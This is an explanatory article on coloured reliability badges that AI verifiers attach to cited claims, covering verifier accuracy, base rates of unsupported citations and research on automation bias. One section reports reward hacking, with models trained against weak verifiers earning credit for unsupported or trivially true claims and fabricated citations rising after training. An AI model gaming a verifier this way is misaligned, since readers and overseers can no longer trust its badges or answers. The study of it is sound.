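# Machine-generated reliability badges and human trust

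## What is a reliability badge, and what would it mean for one to work?

A reliability badge is a label, colour or number that software attaches to a claim or a citation to indicate how far a reader can rely on it. Such badges appear in AI systems that answer questions in prose and cite sources, such as research assistants, legal drafting tools and chatbots. The cited source does not always contain what the answer attributes to it, and checking every link takes time. Some developers have therefore added a second program, a *verifier*, which compares each claim with a source and assigns the claim a badge.

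Suppose a scriptwriter asks an AI assistant how a city coped with a heatwave. The answer has three sentences, each with a quotation and a numbered citation. The first quotation, from a city report, is that the council "opened forty cooling centres", and it is underlined in green. The second, from a health bulletin, is that hospital admissions "rose by about a fifth", and it is underlined in yellow. The third, from a newspaper, is that "most of the dead had lived alone", and it is underlined in red. The scriptwriter has ten minutes. Whether to use the green quotation, look up the yellow one and drop the red one, as the colours suggest, depends on what the software measured before it drew the lines.

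### How the answer and its colours come about

The colours in the example follow Story Assistant, a system that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built for creative professionals who write about climate. Like most tools of its kind, it begins with retrieval, in which a search program picks out passages that look relevant to the question, here from a collection of 162 documents. A language model then writes an answer from those passages. *LeapSpace* (Migani and Larsen, 2026), an introduction to the research assistant sold by the publisher Elsevier, describes the same sequence on a larger scale. That assistant searches by keyword and also by meaning, which it compares by turning the question and the documents into lists of numbers and looking for the closest matches. The model then receives ten or more passages, with an instruction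 to use only the information and citations in them.

Each system still has to attach sources to its sentences. In Story Assistant, the language model writes the quotation and its citation as part of the answer. Other systems search for a matching passage after the text is written, so the link may lead to a document that was not used to produce the sentence.

Errors can occur at any of these points. The search can return an outdated passage, the model can alter a figure, and a citation can point to the wrong document. Xu and colleagues checked the 84 quotations their system had marked yellow or red and found 37 fabrications and 36 misattributions.

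For the verifier, the clearest public description is Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation of a checking service that developers can build into their own chatbots. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for writing an answer from retrieved passages.) The service takes a finished answer and up to 200 reference passages, and it responds in under half a second. It works roughly like this:

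1. It splits the answer into claims, treating each sentence as one claim. It skips sentences such as "Here is what I found", which assert nothing that needs a source.
2. For each claim it looks for passages that bear on it.
3. It compares the two. A passage has to entail the whole claim, so a sentence that names Google's founders correctly and gets the year wrong counts as ungrounded.
4. It gives the claim a score between 0 and 1, and the answer an overall score that loosely approximates the share of grounded claims.
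5. It applies a threshold, 0.6 unless the developer changes it, to decide whether a claim gets a citation.

Using the sentence as the unit has odd effects. One of Google Cloud's worked examples is an answer about the film *Titanic*, with one sentence naming James Cameron as director and another naming Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as its stars. Winslet was in the film and Pitt was not. The second sentence gets no citation, and the whole answer scores 0.54. A reader who saw only a red mark on that sentence could not tell whether it was half right or entirely made up. In another example from the same documentation, the sentence "It was released in 1997" cites a passage that contains no release date, yet the overall score is 0.99. This may be a slip in the documentation rather than real output, but a reader would find such a mismatch only by opening the passage.

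Story Assistant's verifier is much simpler, since it compares wording and not meaning. A quotation that matches the source word for word scores 1.0. One with paraphrase or omissions scores between 0.4 and 1.0, depending on how many words overlap, and one that shares only scattered keywords scores below 0.4. The system shows scores of 0.8 and above as green, scores from 0.4 up to 0.8 as yellow, and lower scores as red. The colours hide some information, since quotations scoring 0.41 and 0.79 both appear yellow, while one scoring 0.80 appears green. A stricter threshold for green gives fewer bad claims a favourable badge (*false reassurance*) but gives more good ones an unfavourable badge (*false alarms*).

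### What a green mark can mean

The green line under "opened forty cooling centres" means that those four words occur in the city report. If the report continues "on paper, though only eleven had staff", the quotation matches but the report does not support the claim that the city opened forty centres. The report could also state without qualification that forty opened, and so support the claim, but the claim would still be false if the council had miscounted.

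A badge can therefore mean at least three things: that the quotation matches the source, that the source supports the claim, or that the claim is true. Xu and colleagues state that their score measures only whether an answer matches the documents supplied, not whether it is true. One of their participants called answers about hydrogen "misleading and not factually correct", and another complained of outdated sources. Matching quotations to sources would not have caught either problem. Google Cloud's service tests whether the source supports the claim, but its documentation also describes the score as an indication of the response's "overall accuracy", which a reader would naturally take to mean truth.

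Commercial products differ considerably in which finding they report, and LeapSpace reports two separately. Its Link to Statement feature gives a short paragraph on how closely a claim aligns with its cited source and highlights the relevant passage. This is strictly a note rather than a coloured label. Claim Radar addresses whether a correctly cited claim holds up in the wider literature. According to Elsevier's *Research with confidence*, it finds up to 40 relevant sources in the Scopus index, leaves out the neutral ones and plots how many of the rest support the claim, contradict it or give a mixed picture. This is a better guide to whether the claim is true than any single citation, but it is still a count of papers, and if a field shared a mistake, the graph would still show support for the mistaken claim. Elsevier's product page, *How LeapSpace supports trust and security*, still listed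 both features in November 2026.

One detail of the design matters more than it may seem. In Elsevier's announcement, the reader opens Claim Radar by clicking a small shield next to a claim, and every claim has one. A shield beside every claim carries no information about any of them, but someone in a hurry could easily take it for approval. (Migani and Larsen's version has an ellipsis in that place, which carries less risk of this.)

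In law, the publisher LexisNexis announced Shepard's Verify Trust Markers in May 2026. The software flags any legal citation in a draft that it cannot match to a real authority. LexisNexis claims only that it confirms that the authority "exists and is retrievable". In LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026), the journalist Bob Ambrogi infers that the tool cannot confirm whether a case supports the proposition for which a lawyer cites it, a common failure in the court cases about AI errors. An existence check is useful, but weaker than all three findings above. Vaquill, a smaller legal AI company, instead combines several tests in one label. According to Vaquill's *Answer verification*, a claim is labelled "Verified" if it passes tests of quotation, of the citation's existence, of meaning and of reasoning. A claim that passes only some of them is labelled "Partially Verified",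 so the same label can mark a slightly garbled quotation and a conclusion that does not follow from the case.

Google's Gemini chatbot had perhaps the most literal version of the coloured badge in its "Double-check response" button. In May 2024 Google explained that a green highlight meant its search engine had found content "likely similar" to the statement. Orange meant that the search had found either content likely to differ from the statement or nothing relevant, two very different results for a reader. The link beside a green statement did not necessarily lead to a source Gemini had used. A year later, Google's *Supercharge your creativity. Stay in control* made the stronger claim that the button showed which statements were "corroborated or contradicted on the web". Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a note on interface design, lists the messages users saw while they waited, ending with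 "Check completed". The feature may since have been removed. By October 2026 the help article had become Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which covers links to sources but does not mention the button, its colours or any withdrawal.

### Badges and stated confidence

A verifier's badge differs from a language model's statement of its own confidence, though the two are easy to confuse. The badge shows the result of comparing two texts, and the reader can repeat that comparison by opening the source, whereas a confidence figure is an estimate of how likely the model's answer is to be right and gives the reader nothing to inspect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied several forms of confidence statement, including a high or low label, a percentage and phrases such as "I can't confirm this information".

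A matching score and a model's confidence may look the same on screen. Xu and colleagues call their matching score "confidence", and one participant reported more trust after seeing 100 per cent, which meant only that the wording matched. Warren and colleagues found that people interpret "confidence" in conflicting ways even when it does come from the model.

### Trust, reliance and what the numbers should do

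*Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Reliance* is whether a person accepts, rejects or checks the output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) insists on the distinction because a person can have one without the other. Trust influences the intention to rely on a system, but so do the wishes to save time and avoid risk. The scriptwriter may think poorly of the assistant and still paste in its sentence because the deadline is close. *Over-reliance* is accepting output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting output that is right. The paper reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for avoiding both, so making everybody more suspicious would not achieve it.

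A badge has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often the claims are right, so that 80 per cent of the claims marked "80%" hold up. It has good *discrimination* if it separates the right claims from the wrong ones. An invented example shows the difference. Three badges mark the same 100 citations, of which 80 are supported and 20 are not.

| Badge | Number shown | Citations with that number | Supported | Unsupported |
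|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 96% | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| B | 32% | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| C | 99% | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| C | 70% | 25 | 8 | 17 |

Badge A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reader tell good citations from bad ones. A reader with time for 25 checks can only pick at random and will find about 5 of the 20 bad citations. Badge B is equally well calibrated, and a reader who checks the 25 citations in its low group will find 17 bad ones. Badge C sorts the citations exactly as B does, so a reader who uses it only to decide where to look will also find 17. But C's numbers are wrong, and a reader who believes the "70%" it gives that group will expect only 7 or 8 of the 25 to be bad.

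Calibration and discrimination also apply to people. A person's trust is calibrated if it matches how reliable the system is, and a person discriminates well if they accept correct claims and reject incorrect ones.

### Directing the check or replacing it

A badge can help a reader decide what to check, or it can give the reader a reason not to open the source at all. Warren and colleagues heard about both uses from the eight chatbot users they interviewed. One said that an indicator of confidence helped to decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean that the system had already done the verifying, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Designers do not fully control how readers use a badge. Xu and colleagues meant yellow and red as prompts to check, but using those colors as prompts also implies that green needs no checking.

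For directing a reader's checks, discrimination matters most, and a badge succeeds if it helps the reader catch more bad claims for the same effort. How much it helps depends heavily on what the reader would have done without it. With badge B, someone who would have checked nothing now makes 25 checks, of which 17 find errors and 8 are false alarms. Someone who would have opened all 100 sources saves 75 checks but misses 3 errors.

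It is harder for a badge to replace the reader's own checking. Claims with a favourable badge must be right often enough for the reader's purpose, and readers need to know roughly how often they are right. Three bad citations in 75 may be tolerable in background notes for a film but not in a court filing. The badge must also be based on a check of what the reader needs to know. Even if a badge correctly showed that every cited case exists, a lawyer would still have to read the cases to see whether they support the argument.

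Higher trust is not enough for a badge to succeed at either job. Elsevier introduces Claim Radar with a survey in which 58 per cent of researchers used AI in their work but only 22 per cent of those said they trusted it, and it presents the badges as a way to build confidence. A badge could raise that 22 per cent simply by looking official. The rise would be an improvement only if researchers became more willing to accept claims that hold up without also becoming more willing to accept those that do not.

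## How accurate are the systems that issue the badges?

Benchmarks test a verifier on claims and passages that people have already labelled, and measure how often it gives false reassurance or raises a false alarm. The public leaderboard for this task, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 test claims from eleven datasets. It ranks verifiers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims a verifier passes and the share of unsupported claims it flags. A program that passed everything would score 50 per cent.

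*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best average score in November 2026 was about 79.5. The paper's own system, which combines three models, matched a single model called nimble-v4-max. Its scores varied widely by dataset. It scored 91 on one and 60 on another, ExpertQA, where the six best published systems also scored about 60, not far above guessing.

Hobbs and Hinson also report that two of the commercial models in their system, when used alone, each passed about 89 per cent of supported claims but flagged only about 67 per cent of unsupported ones. Badges based on either model would mark about a third of unsupported claims green.

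Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found the opposite tendency. They planted errors in a long report with citations and had eight general-purpose language models judge its 624 pairs of claim and source. The models rejected about 86 per cent of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the obvious ones, such as negations. But they also rejected 18 to 47 per cent of the good citations, depending on the model. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest and was not measurably better at judging support. The test used one document, in which over 80 per cent of the claims lacked support, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary answers.

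Much of the difference between verifiers is in how strict a threshold they set for passing a claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested five verifiers on 208 scientific claims with human labels. The most lenient passed 90 per cent of the supported claims and flagged 54 per cent of the unsupported ones. The strictest flagged 97 per cent of the unsupported claims but passed only 25 per cent of the supported ones. The three verifiers that gave graded scores were about equally good at telling the two kinds of claim apart, each scoring a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one nearly nine times in ten.

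Goo and colleagues ran the same three verifiers on 300 cited sentences from AI research assistants and found that when one verifier flagged a citation, another passed it 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Readers would notice this disagreement, because two products could put red marks on mostly different sentences of the same answer.

### How well people do the same task

All these scores treat human labels as the right answer, and people disagree about support too. The usual measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

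κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each call 80 per cent of citations supported. They would agree on 68 per cent of them by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 90 per cent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) used a large language model in *FACTUM* to judge whether cited documents supported the sentences that cited them, then had two people assess 100 of the same cases. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, and the AI judge agreed with the human labels at 0.68 on average. The 0.03 gap means little with only 100 cases, so the AI judge seems to have done about as well as a second person would have on sentences with one citation each. But two judges with a kappa near 0.7 can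 still differ on one citation in ten, as the worked figures show. Leung and colleagues' eight judges scored between 0.58 and 0.70 on factual support.

Agreement was much weaker in a larger exercise at TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems for which the US standards institute NIST trains human judges. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how OpenAI's GPT-4o and the human judges labelled a passage's support for a sentence as full, partial or none. They chose the same label for 56 per cent of 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18 per cent of pairs, compared with 35 per cent for the judges. On a second set of topics, the judges saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72 per cent. Seeing the label may have helped the judges avoid mistakes, or they may have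 simply gone along with it; the study's design makes it impossible to tell which.

When GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed, the humans were not always right. Another person re-read 537 of the disputed pairs and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original human judge about a third of the time. Some judges had missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others had apparently relied on what they already knew about the topic. So a verifier that scores 80 per cent against human labels may be somewhat more accurate than that.

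### How many citations are unsupported

A badge's usefulness also depends on the base rate, the share of citations that are unsupported before any badge is applied. Recent estimates vary widely. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models search the web and write research reports. Among the leading commercial models, over 94 per cent of links worked and over 80 per cent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim for only 39 to 77 per cent of citations. When the researchers allowed more searching, raising the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures probably overstate the problem a little, because the method applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

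Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach far more people. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit by Oumi, a company whose products include verification models. About 91 per cent of the overviews answered the question correctly, but the cited sources supported only 67 per cent of the individual claims. Oumi compared each claim with the short extract that Google's link pointed to, and Google may have drawn on other text. Google also objected that the test questions did not resemble real searches. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's republication of a New York Times article, reports that answers became more accurate between October 2025 and February 2026, while the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37 to 56 per cent. The short extracts and unrealistic questions explain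 this rise less easily than they explain the low level of support.

Other audits found higher accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which 78 per cent of citations from OpenAI's research tool were accurate, as were 94 per cent of those from Claude with search. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40 to 80 per cent across several research tools. Hobbs and Hinson quote a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the latest models from four leading developers still added unsupported material to between 6.5 and 19.2 per cent of their summaries, even when given the source document.

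A system's accuracy also depends on what it checks. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations by biomedical research agents and found that 0.7 per cent had invented identifiers, while 15.9 per cent pointed to the wrong paper. A tool that confirms only that a source exists, as LexisNexis's does, would miss nearly all of these errors.

Most of these estimates come from AI judges, so they depend on how strict the judges are. Goo and colleagues ran their five verifiers on the same set of answers. The measured rate of unsupported citations ranged from about 3 per cent with the most lenient verifier to as much as 18 per cent with the strictest, largely because the strict ones rejected good citations.

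### Why verifiers make mistakes

Paraphrase can lead a verifier to reject supported claims or accept unsupported ones. A verifier that compares words, like Story Assistant's, gives a fair paraphrase a lower score and can pass a contradiction. In Goo and colleagues' data, passages that refuted a claim shared about as many words with it as passages that supported it. A verifier that compares meaning can accept a claim that is only close to what the source says. In the TREC exercise, GPT-4o failed to distinguish police from security specialists.

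Sentences that assert several things are harder still. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and rated the whole sentence as fully supported. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 53,447 wrong approvals by AI graders that checked answers against lists of required points. In a third of them, the requirement had two parts and the answer met only one.

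When a sentence combines facts from different sources, a verifier that requires one passage to support the whole sentence will flag it even if every citation is good. The verifier can instead check the sentence against all the cited passages together, but this is harder. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that models had more difficulty with Hover, a dataset whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, than with two datasets of mostly simpler claims.

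Missing context, such as the staffing of the forty cooling centres, is hard to detect because the verifier has to notice what the answer leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested language models on flawed chains of reasoning rather than citations, and omissions were the hardest error to detect. The models found 31 per cent of omissions with a general instruction and 79 per cent with one that listed the types of error, at the same rate of false alarms. A developer's choice of prompt, which readers never see, could therefore change how reliable a green badge is. The verifier may also lack context itself. Goo and colleagues warn that giving it only the opening of each passage inflates the count of unsupported citations several times over.

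Reading a source more accurately does not help when the source is wrong. The New York Times found an AI Overview that dated the opening of the Bob Marley museum to 1987, a year late. A Wikipedia page it cited gave both 1986 and 1987, so a verifier could have found support for the wrong year. In another case, the podcast host Thomas Germain published a spoof blog post that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and a day later Google's answer repeated the ranking. A verifier with that post as its source should mark the claim as supported.

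The last cause is that most verifiers are language models checking other language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time (cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026).

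Models are especially likely to accept their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to medical image questions without revealing which model had written them, and each model accepted its own wrong answers more often than those of others. A different model is a better checker, but its reviews are far from independent of the first model's. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the defects found by two reviews from one model overlapped by 52 per cent, and those found by different models overlapped by 37 to 46 per cent.

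### When a generator is trained to pass

Developers also use verifiers in training. An AI judge provided part of the training reward for *DR Tulu* (2025), a research assistant, by scoring each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 according to how well the cited passages supported it. This kind of training reinforces whatever the judge approves, even when the judge is wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect using required points in medical and science answers rather than citations. They trained a small model against a single verifier and had three stronger models re-examine the points for which the small model had newly earned credit. With a weak verifier, the share of new credits that all three stronger models rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not climb.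 The weak verifier made about seven times as many wrong approvals as the strong one, but in nearly the same mix: half-met requirements, content that the answer never stated, and passages on the right topic that made a different point.

A generator can also become less useful while making claims that a verifier rightly accepts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model by five published methods, and none clearly beat the original model overall. One method rewarded any claim that evidence supported, and 36 per cent of the biographies it produced contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that models drifted towards irrelevant facts and trivially true statements when trained with a graded factuality score, and less so with an all-or-nothing score. Such answers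 would correctly receive mostly green badges, but readers would learn less from them.

Leaving citations out of the reward does not improve them either. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found that training agents to give correct answers had no measurable effect on whether they cited the passages they had used. In Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), fabricated citations rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent after the later stages of training. A scoring model given only surface features rated the later models' output higher 86 per cent of the time, because that output contained more citations. Naboulsi calls reward hacking a possible but unproven explanation, since the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite.

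None of these experiments trained a generator against a verifier and then showed readers that verifier's badges. Doing so would probably make green badges more common and less reliable, without changing the verifier's benchmark score. Using one verifier for training and another for the badges should help, but the benefit would be limited because verifiers tend to fail in similar ways.

### The same verifier in two settings

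A hypothetical verifier flags 80 per cent of unsupported citations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. It checks 1,000 citations from an assistant, 100 of which are unsupported. It flags 80 of those and misses 20. It also flags 45 of the 900 good citations and passes 855. The verifier therefore issues 875 green badges, of which 20 (2.3 per cent) are wrong, and 125 red badges, of which 80 (64 per cent) are correct.

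If 300 of the 1,000 are unsupported instead, which is close to Oumi's figure for AI Overviews, the verifier flags 240 of them and misses 60. It also wrongly flags 35 of the 700 supported ones. Of the 725 green badges, 60 are false (8.3 per cent), and of the 275 red ones, 240 are correct (87 per cent). A green badge is now more than three times as likely to be wrong as in the previous example, even though the software is the same.

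The table adds two other verifiers. The lenient one has the error rates of Hobbs and Hinson's two commercial models. The strict one catches 90 per cent of unsupported citations and wrongly flags 30 per cent of good ones, which is within the range Leung and colleagues found.

| Verifier | Unsupported per 1,000 | Green badges | False reassurances | Red badges | Deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example (80% caught, 5% wrongly flagged) | 100 | 875 | 20 (2.3%) | 125 | 80 (64%) |
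| Example | 300 | 725 | 60 (8.3%) | 275 | 240 (87%) |
| Lenient (67% caught, 11% wrongly flagged) | 100 | 834 | 33 (4.0%) | 166 | 67 (40%) |
| Lenient | 300 | 722 | 99 (13.7%) | 278 | 201 (72%) |
| Strict (90% caught, 30% wrongly flagged) | 100 | 640 | 10 (1.6%) | 360 | 90 (25%) |
| Strict | 300 | 520 | 30 (5.8%) | 480 | 270 (56%) |

The example verifier has a lower false-alarm rate than either of the realistic ones, and the example may be optimistic. With the strict verifier and 100 unsupported citations, three in four red badges are false alarms. With the lenient verifier and 300 unsupported citations, about one in seven green badges is wrong.

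The arithmetic also holds only if a verifier catches the same share of errors everywhere, which is doubtful. Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90 per cent of easy cases, in which the cited passage came from elsewhere in the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37 per cent of harder cases, in which the passage was on topic but did not support the claim. Suppose a careful assistant makes only 100 unsupported citations per 1,000, all of the harder kind. If the verifier catches 37 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good citations, 63 of its 918 green badges are false, or 6.9 per cent. That is nearly as bad as the example verifier's result for an assistant with three times as many errors. Goo and colleagues' remedy is to reset the threshold using labelled errors from the setting where the verifier will work, which restores the catch rate but flags more good citations.

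## What does research on alarms and automated aids lead us to expect?

A false green badge does harm only if the reader accepts it, and the harm from a false red badge depends on what the reader does about it. Very few experiments have measured how readers respond to badges on citations, but psychologists have spent about forty years studying how pilots, plant operators and radiologists work with fallible warning systems. A red badge is like an alarm in those studies, and a green badge is like the absence of an alarm, except that the reader sees an explicit signal.

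### Complacency and bias

*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system because it usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those. Its detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied.

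When monitoring was the only task, the effect disappeared and people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from dividing attention between tasks, as a scriptwriter does when drafting a scene while glancing at coloured underlines.

*Automation bias* is following an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. It can affect people even when they are looking directly at the evidence. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers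 gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These differences overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they also include the loss of any benefit from correct ones. The review also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI product was simulated.

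Experience protected readers more in a smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 23 per cent of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63 per cent without the AI. Very experienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable with or without the AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the AI could still have had a modest effect on experts.

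### Complying with an alarm and relying on its silence

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance on silence*, which Meyer called simply "reliance", is taking no action while the alarm is silent. A person can do a lot of one and little of the other. Someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast will stop getting up for it but may still sleep soundly when it is quiet. If the detector once failed to go off during a fire, its owner will start checking for smoke but will still run when it sounds.

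This is why false alarms should mainly damage compliance and misses should mainly damage reliance on silence. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler's 2024 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, reviews the experiments that tested this. In one, Dixon and Wickens had people fly ten simulated missions while watching gauges for system failures. An automated aid either gave five false alarms along with ten correct ones or missed five failures. People monitored the gauges worse when the aid gave false alarms, and did worse on the other flying tasks when it missed failures, presumably because they could not rely on silence and had to keep looking at the gauges.

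In a later experiment, Dixon and colleagues (2007) found that misses reduced only people's reliance on the aid's silence, while false alarms also reduced their compliance with its alarms. People whose aid gave false alarms also did worse on a simultaneous tracking task than people with no aid. One proposed explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so damage trust in the whole system. Yet according to Schuler, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reported that student pilots performed better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made the two errors equally often. A false traffic alert may do little harm if the pilot can settle it with a quick look at the display.

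People can also be very sensitive to misses. In another experiment that Schuler describes, Gérard and Manzey simulated a chemical plant and varied how often the alarm was right. When the share of correct alarms fell from 90 to 70 per cent, people's unchecked compliance fell by roughly 25 per cent. Their unchecked reliance on silence fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98 to 93 per cent. In Schuler's own pooled analysis, however, responses to alarms and to silence did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

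For badges, the relevant quantities are the share of green badges that are correct and the share of red badges that are deserved. In the worked examples above, 86 to 98 per cent of green badges were correct, and 25 to 87 per cent of red badges were deserved. Readers who learned these figures would have good reason to rely heavily on green badges, and their compliance with red ones would vary widely between products.

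### The 70 per cent figure

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 results from 20 studies that compared people working with and without an imperfect diagnostic aid. They fitted a line relating the aid's reliability to its benefit, and the benefit fell to zero at a reliability of about 70 per cent. Below that, people did worse with the aid than on their own.

The number is often quoted as a threshold, but the evidence for it is imprecise. Schuler reports that reliability explained 41 per cent of the variation between results, so more than half came from other differences between the studies. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 75 per cent and add that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it. Above the threshold, people do better with an aid than without one, but usually not as well as if they always followed it. Schuler also cites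 a 2021 experiment by Bartlett and McCarley with aids between 60 and 96 per cent reliable. The more reliable aids improved people's judgements, but people used them less efficiently than the less reliable ones. The threshold therefore reflects how people used the aids as well as how reliable the aids were.

Overall reliability is also a poor measure for citation badges, because most citations may be good. If 100 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, a verifier that marks everything green is right 90 per cent of the time but catches none of the unsupported ones. The strict verifier in the earlier table would be right 72 per cent of the time and the lenient one 87 per cent. All three pass the 70 per cent test, although only a quarter of the strict verifier's red badges are correct and the useless all-green verifier scores highest. A useful threshold would have to measure wrong green badges and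 wrong red badges separately, and compare the result with what the reader would have done unaided.

### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

The closest older parallel to a false green badge comes from breast screening. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The marks are meant to draw attention to places the reader might overlook, and readers are not supposed to treat a film without marks as normal.

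In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues chose 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had correctly marked only ten of the cancers. It had marked the wrong place on 11 and nothing on nine. Twenty film readers saw the cases with the software's output and decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. Nineteen other readers later judged the same cases without the output.

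| Case | Number of cases | Correct decisions without the software | Correct decisions with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marks in the wrong place | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, with marks | 12 | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 88% | 94% |

Readers with the software recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. When these were left out, readers still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers with the software (33 per cent) than without it (54 per cent).

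Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results and could not assign readers at random, which seriously weakens the comparison. The two groups also seem to have differed in general caution. The readers with the software recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even when the software had marked the cancer correctly and so can hardly have misled them. The gap was 9 points for correctly marked cancers and 25 points for unmarked ones. Subtracting the first from the second gives a rough estimate of 16 points for the harm done by missing marks. This correction is uncertain because the 9-point gap was not statistically significant.

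Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways the harm could arise. Readers may have become complacent and searched unmarked films less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The second would be harder to prevent, because telling readers to look carefully would not help those who had already noticed the ambiguous feature.

Relying on the absence of marks was also fairly sensible, given what these readers knew. All of them had taken part in an earlier trial with the same software. In each set of 60 films from that trial, between one in twelve and one in four of the unmarked films showed a cancer, compared with one in three in the new set. The researchers did not tell the readers about the change, and some seem not to have noticed it. Of the 20 readers, only ten returned a questionnaire. Four of those thought the software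 had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting. Something similar could happen to someone who learns to rely on green badges for easy questions and then moves to a subject where the verifier does badly.

In the earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the software, which made no significant difference to the share of cancers they caught or the share of healthy women they correctly cleared. Alberdi and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that readers made better decisions on doubtful healthy cases when they had the software, apparently because they took the absence of marks as reassurance. The same habit would be harmful when the software failed to mark a cancer. An evaluation that reported only overall accuracy could have missed both the benefit and the harm.

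The software also missed cancers mostly on difficult films. Readers working without it caught 90 per cent of the cancers it had marked correctly but only 46 per cent of those it had left unmarked. Citation verifiers seem to share this problem, since Goo and colleagues' threshold caught far fewer errors when the cited passage was on topic, and a hurried reader is likely to overlook those errors too.

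### A verdict on every case

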